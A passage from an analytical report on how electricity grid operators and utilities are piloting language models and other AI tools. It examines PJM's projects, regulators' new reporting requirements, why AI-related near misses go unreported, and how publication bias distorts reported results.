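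PJM concluded that the chatbot was "not perfect" but could make staff much more productive and leave experts with fewer questions to answer. Walter and colleagues give no error rate, although the pilot was meant to evaluate accuracy as well as usefulness. They don't say whether any of the users were control room staff. A wrong answer about a tariff clause wastes money or time, so success on tariff questions wouldn't show that the chatbot is safe for switching questions.

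Using public manuals was sensible because they contain no confidential details of the control systems, so a leak would do little harm. The experts staff used to ask could have marked a sample of the chatbot's answers with little effort, which would have made the pilot a proper test.

As of August 2025, ERCOT had not reported using any language model. Its staff can see machine-learning forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads in an internal tool for analysing market problems. ERCOT does not report that these forecasts feed into dispatch. Another tool, still in development, checks real-time prices for errors. Some of its methods are based on transformers, the architecture used in language models, but the tool analyses prices and dispatch inputs, not text.

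ERCOT attributes its slow progress to practical obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. Few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools, because it has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems. Cybersecurity rules also limit its use of the cloud. The shortage of machine-learning skills affects safety too, because staff who can't build a tool may struggle to notice when a supplier's tool gets worse.

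California's grid operator has been testing an assistant for outage reports, a task that suits a language model better than forecasting because the reports are text. PJM had tried to use older methods for a related task, identifying outage tickets that involved switching on new transmission equipment. Few tickets do, which makes the task hard to learn and accuracy a misleading measure. If the share were 1%, a program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate without identifying any of these tickets.

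PJM found a method with a reasonable balance between missed cases and false alarms, but never put it into production. Each company wrote its tickets differently, so the software had to prepare each company's text separately. PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement, even though Walter and colleagues call the existing manual process "error-prone". A current language model might handle different writing styles much better, so the task seems worth testing again. A fair test would compare the model's errors with those that staff make now.

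### Tools that aren't language models

In September 2026 Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, announced that it was working with Google to modernise its load forecasting and financial planning. Utility Dive reports that the load forecasts will use WeatherNext 2, a Google model that predicts the weather up to 15 days ahead. Gemini, Google's language model, is for financial planning and not for forecasting demand.

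Santee Cooper's finance chief said that a one-degree change in temperature can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortage could cost up to \$100,000 an hour in emergency power. She expects better forecasts to save millions of dollars a year, but the announcement included no measured improvement. At up to \$100,000 an hour, saving \$2 million would mean avoiding at least 20 hours of emergency purchases.

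A Google representative said that conventional forecasts do "a pretty good job" 24 to 48 hours ahead and become much less accurate after that. Most of the improvement over them should therefore be in forecasts made several days ahead, when a utility buys fuel and schedules maintenance. Next-day unit commitment may benefit little.

Santee Cooper says that people will remain accountable and responsible for managing risk, and that staff will learn how to handle confidential data. It also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes autonomously. It declined to tell Utility Dive which ones, so outsiders can't judge whether any of them affect the grid.

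The term "generative AI" causes similar confusion. National Grid is using a platform from the company GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers in New York. GridCARE describes its method as generative AI, but the platform searches through possible grid operating conditions and is used for planning rather than live operation. In an opinion piece for Utility Dive, Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, cites a Turkish utility that improved its demand forecasts with a generative adversarial network. Such a network is generative because it learns to produce realistic data, but it isn't a language model.

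The trial of TenneT's GridOptions gives the clearest account of control-room operators using a tool, but GridOptions isn't a language model. PNNL's planned tests with Amazon will take place in a research facility, not in a control room responsible for a live grid. Chinese grid companies working to the government's 2027 target for specialised large models have a reason to announce that they have adopted one whether or not it works well. Reports of adoption in China therefore need to be supported by operating results.

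Here is how the better-documented tools compare:

| Company and tool | Kind of AI | Who acts on the output | Safeguards described | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, search of manuals | Language model | Staff | Public documents; selected users | "Not perfect"; no error rate |
| PJM, load-shedding plans | Optimisation and clustering | Operator, if PJM adopts it | Operator verifies the plan before PJM issues it | Successful tests, no report of live use |
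| ERCOT, battery and large-load forecasts | Conventional machine learning | Staff who analyse the market | Average of several methods | Some sample forecasts |
| ERCOT, price errors | Statistics and machine learning | Market staff | Still in development | Faster diagnosis in early results |
| Santee Cooper, load forecast | Weather model | Staff | People stay accountable | Expected savings only |
| TenneT, switching plans | Not a language model | Operator | Several plans with evidence for and against each | High usability; no test with wrong advice |

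None of these accounts includes how often the tool is wrong or how many of its errors operators catch, the two figures that matter most for a safety case.

### What happened to PJM's other projects

PJM's load-shedding project began with a severe windstorm in 2022. PJM ordered American Electric Power, a large utility, to disconnect customers in advance because further failures might have cascaded. PJM's tools and procedures suited a single possible failure that would overload a single piece of equipment, but that day 16 transmission outages were already under way, and ten possible further failures threatened several limits at once.

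The proposed method calculates how much demand to disconnect so that all the limits hold, then lists alternative sets of local lines to switch off. It passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan. Existing procedures deal with one problem at a time, so the operator would need a suitable way to do this. Checking a plan is easier than finding one. The operator could run it through contingency analysis to see whether any of the ten failures would still cause an overload.

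Another project forecast the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. A standard machine-learning method did exceptionally well on some connections, and PJM planned to put it into production. The volunteers who built it had other jobs, and PJM dropped it because no one had been assigned to evaluate and maintain it.

Stopping was probably the safe decision, because forecasting models become less accurate when conditions change. During the pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. A model trained on earlier years would have forecast far too much demand until someone retrained it. That error mostly costs money, but missing a similar rise in demand could leave the grid short of power.

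In two further projects, software detected anomalies in bids on PJM's financial market and in local demand, but staff had no procedure for acting on them. When a storm crossed the region, the demand anomalies moved with it, which gave operators no information they could use. PJM discontinued the demand project.

Burri describes similar experiences at other utilities. He says that projects struggled when managers treated AI as something they could plug in, and that the successful ones involved front-line staff and judged results by operational measures. He also points to decades-old control systems that can't handle the data newer tools need. These are one engineer's personal views, but they fit the experience of PJM, where several projects failed for reasons that no benchmark would detect.

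### What regulators have asked for

On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. So far the order only requires reports, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) says utilities have 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November.

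Each utility must list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. This definition covers conventional load forecasters as well as chatbots. Officials told WXXI News that the review will also look at which type of AI each utility uses, so the reports should help distinguish language models from other AI.

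The order could produce the best public list yet of the tools utilities use. It may still miss the most important control room, because a separate organisation, NYISO, dispatches New York's high-voltage grid. Reviewing policies also won't show how well a tool works, since a utility with an excellent policy on hallucination could still have a chatbot that quotes superseded procedures. The commission could learn much more if it also asked how many of each tool's outputs staff had checked, how many were wrong and how many of those errors operators had acted on.

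In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and ratepayer advocate asked regulators for an "extensive" review of whether AI is helping to run electric, gas and water systems, according to Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*. Their request cites statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI tools. The attorney general and advocate want details of each system, its level of human oversight and any outside suppliers, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They don't allege that any tool has failed.

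*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This opinion is the harshest public judgement so far, and nobody has published a count that would confirm it for utilities.

A survey of other industries makes it plausible that a grid company couldn't trace a language model's wrong answer to its source. In June 2026 the security firm Netwrix reported on 1,889 organisations in 60 industries. According to Utility Dive, about three-quarters weren't fully overseeing what AI tools' accounts did in their systems, and 41% let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Netwrix sells products that address this problem, and control rooms keep stricter records than most offices. Even so, a grid company shouldn't assume that its model's answers are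 traceable. It could test this by picking ten past answers at random and checking whether staff can find the exact passages and data behind each one.

### Why the lack of reported incidents means little

No grid incident or near miss caused by a language model's advice appears to be public. This offers little reassurance, because there are several reasons to think such events wouldn't usually become public.

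Reporting rules mostly depend on what happens to the grid. NERC's event reporting standard, EOP-004, covers events such as a large loss of customer demand or a control centre's complete loss of monitoring. If a tool wrongly clears a line for maintenance and the operator notices just before opening the breakers, the standard doesn't require a report because the grid wasn't affected. The EU's AI Act will require reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but many control-room tools may not count as high-risk, and a near miss isn't a serious incident.

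If the operator opens the breakers and line B overloads, investigators may well record a switching error by the operator, because a person took the action. They would have to ask what the operator had read beforehand, and if Wilden's expert is right, most companies couldn't tell them.

A rough calculation shows that a year without public reports of errors is quite likely even if the tools are far too unreliable. Suppose 20 control rooms use such a tool and each acts on one wrong switching answer a year, which is ten times the limit in the earlier illustration. If one in 20 of these errors causes a reportable event, and half of those reports mention the tool, the public would hear of one case every two years on average. The chance of hearing of none in a given year would be about 61%.

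There may also be few incidents because hardly any control rooms rely on language models for switching. The low score for switching orders in NERC's survey suggests this. If so, the small number of incidents isn't evidence that the models are safe.

Aviation deals with the same problem by letting pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially. Grid operators could share reports about AI tools in a similar way, perhaps through NERC's regional bodies. The reports would be useful even without a reliable error rate, because other companies could learn what to test from a single description of a tool that confused two lines with similar names.

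### Which results companies choose to publish

Company accounts give a more favourable picture than a complete record would, partly because of when they appear. Santee Cooper and Google held their press conference at the start of their project, before there were any results, and National Grid also made its announcement about GridCARE at the start. If either project is later abandoned, the company has no obvious reason to announce it.

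PJM's paper is valuable because it describes failures. Of its six projects, PJM dropped two outright and decided against putting the outage-ticket classifier into production. Most companies publish nothing comparable, so readers usually see announcements but not later cancellations. Reviews of promising uses have a similar bias. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, deliberately concentrates on solutions that are ready to scale up, which is reasonable for policy advice but leaves out projects that didn't work.

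Accurately reported test results can still mislead if companies publish only the best ones. Suppose 20 companies each test the same chatbot on 100 questions, and its true error rate is 5%. By luck alone, there is about a 53% chance that at least one company will see no more than one error. If only that company publishes, the reported error rate will be at most 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

Pilot results also depend on who takes part. PJM gave its chatbot to a selected group, and early users are often the staff most interested in the technology. They may word their questions more carefully and forgive more mistakes than a tired operator on a night shift. Staff who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, and the records may then lack the kinds of questions it failed on. A pilot should record who stopped using the chatbot and why.

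Grid companies may have tested these tools more than their published reports show. A company may have careful measurements of error rates that it can't publish because they would reveal weaknesses in its network or break an agreement with a supplier. But another company deciding whether to buy the same tool can't use figures it hasn't seen. It should make access to earlier customers' test results a condition of the purchase and still run its own tests.
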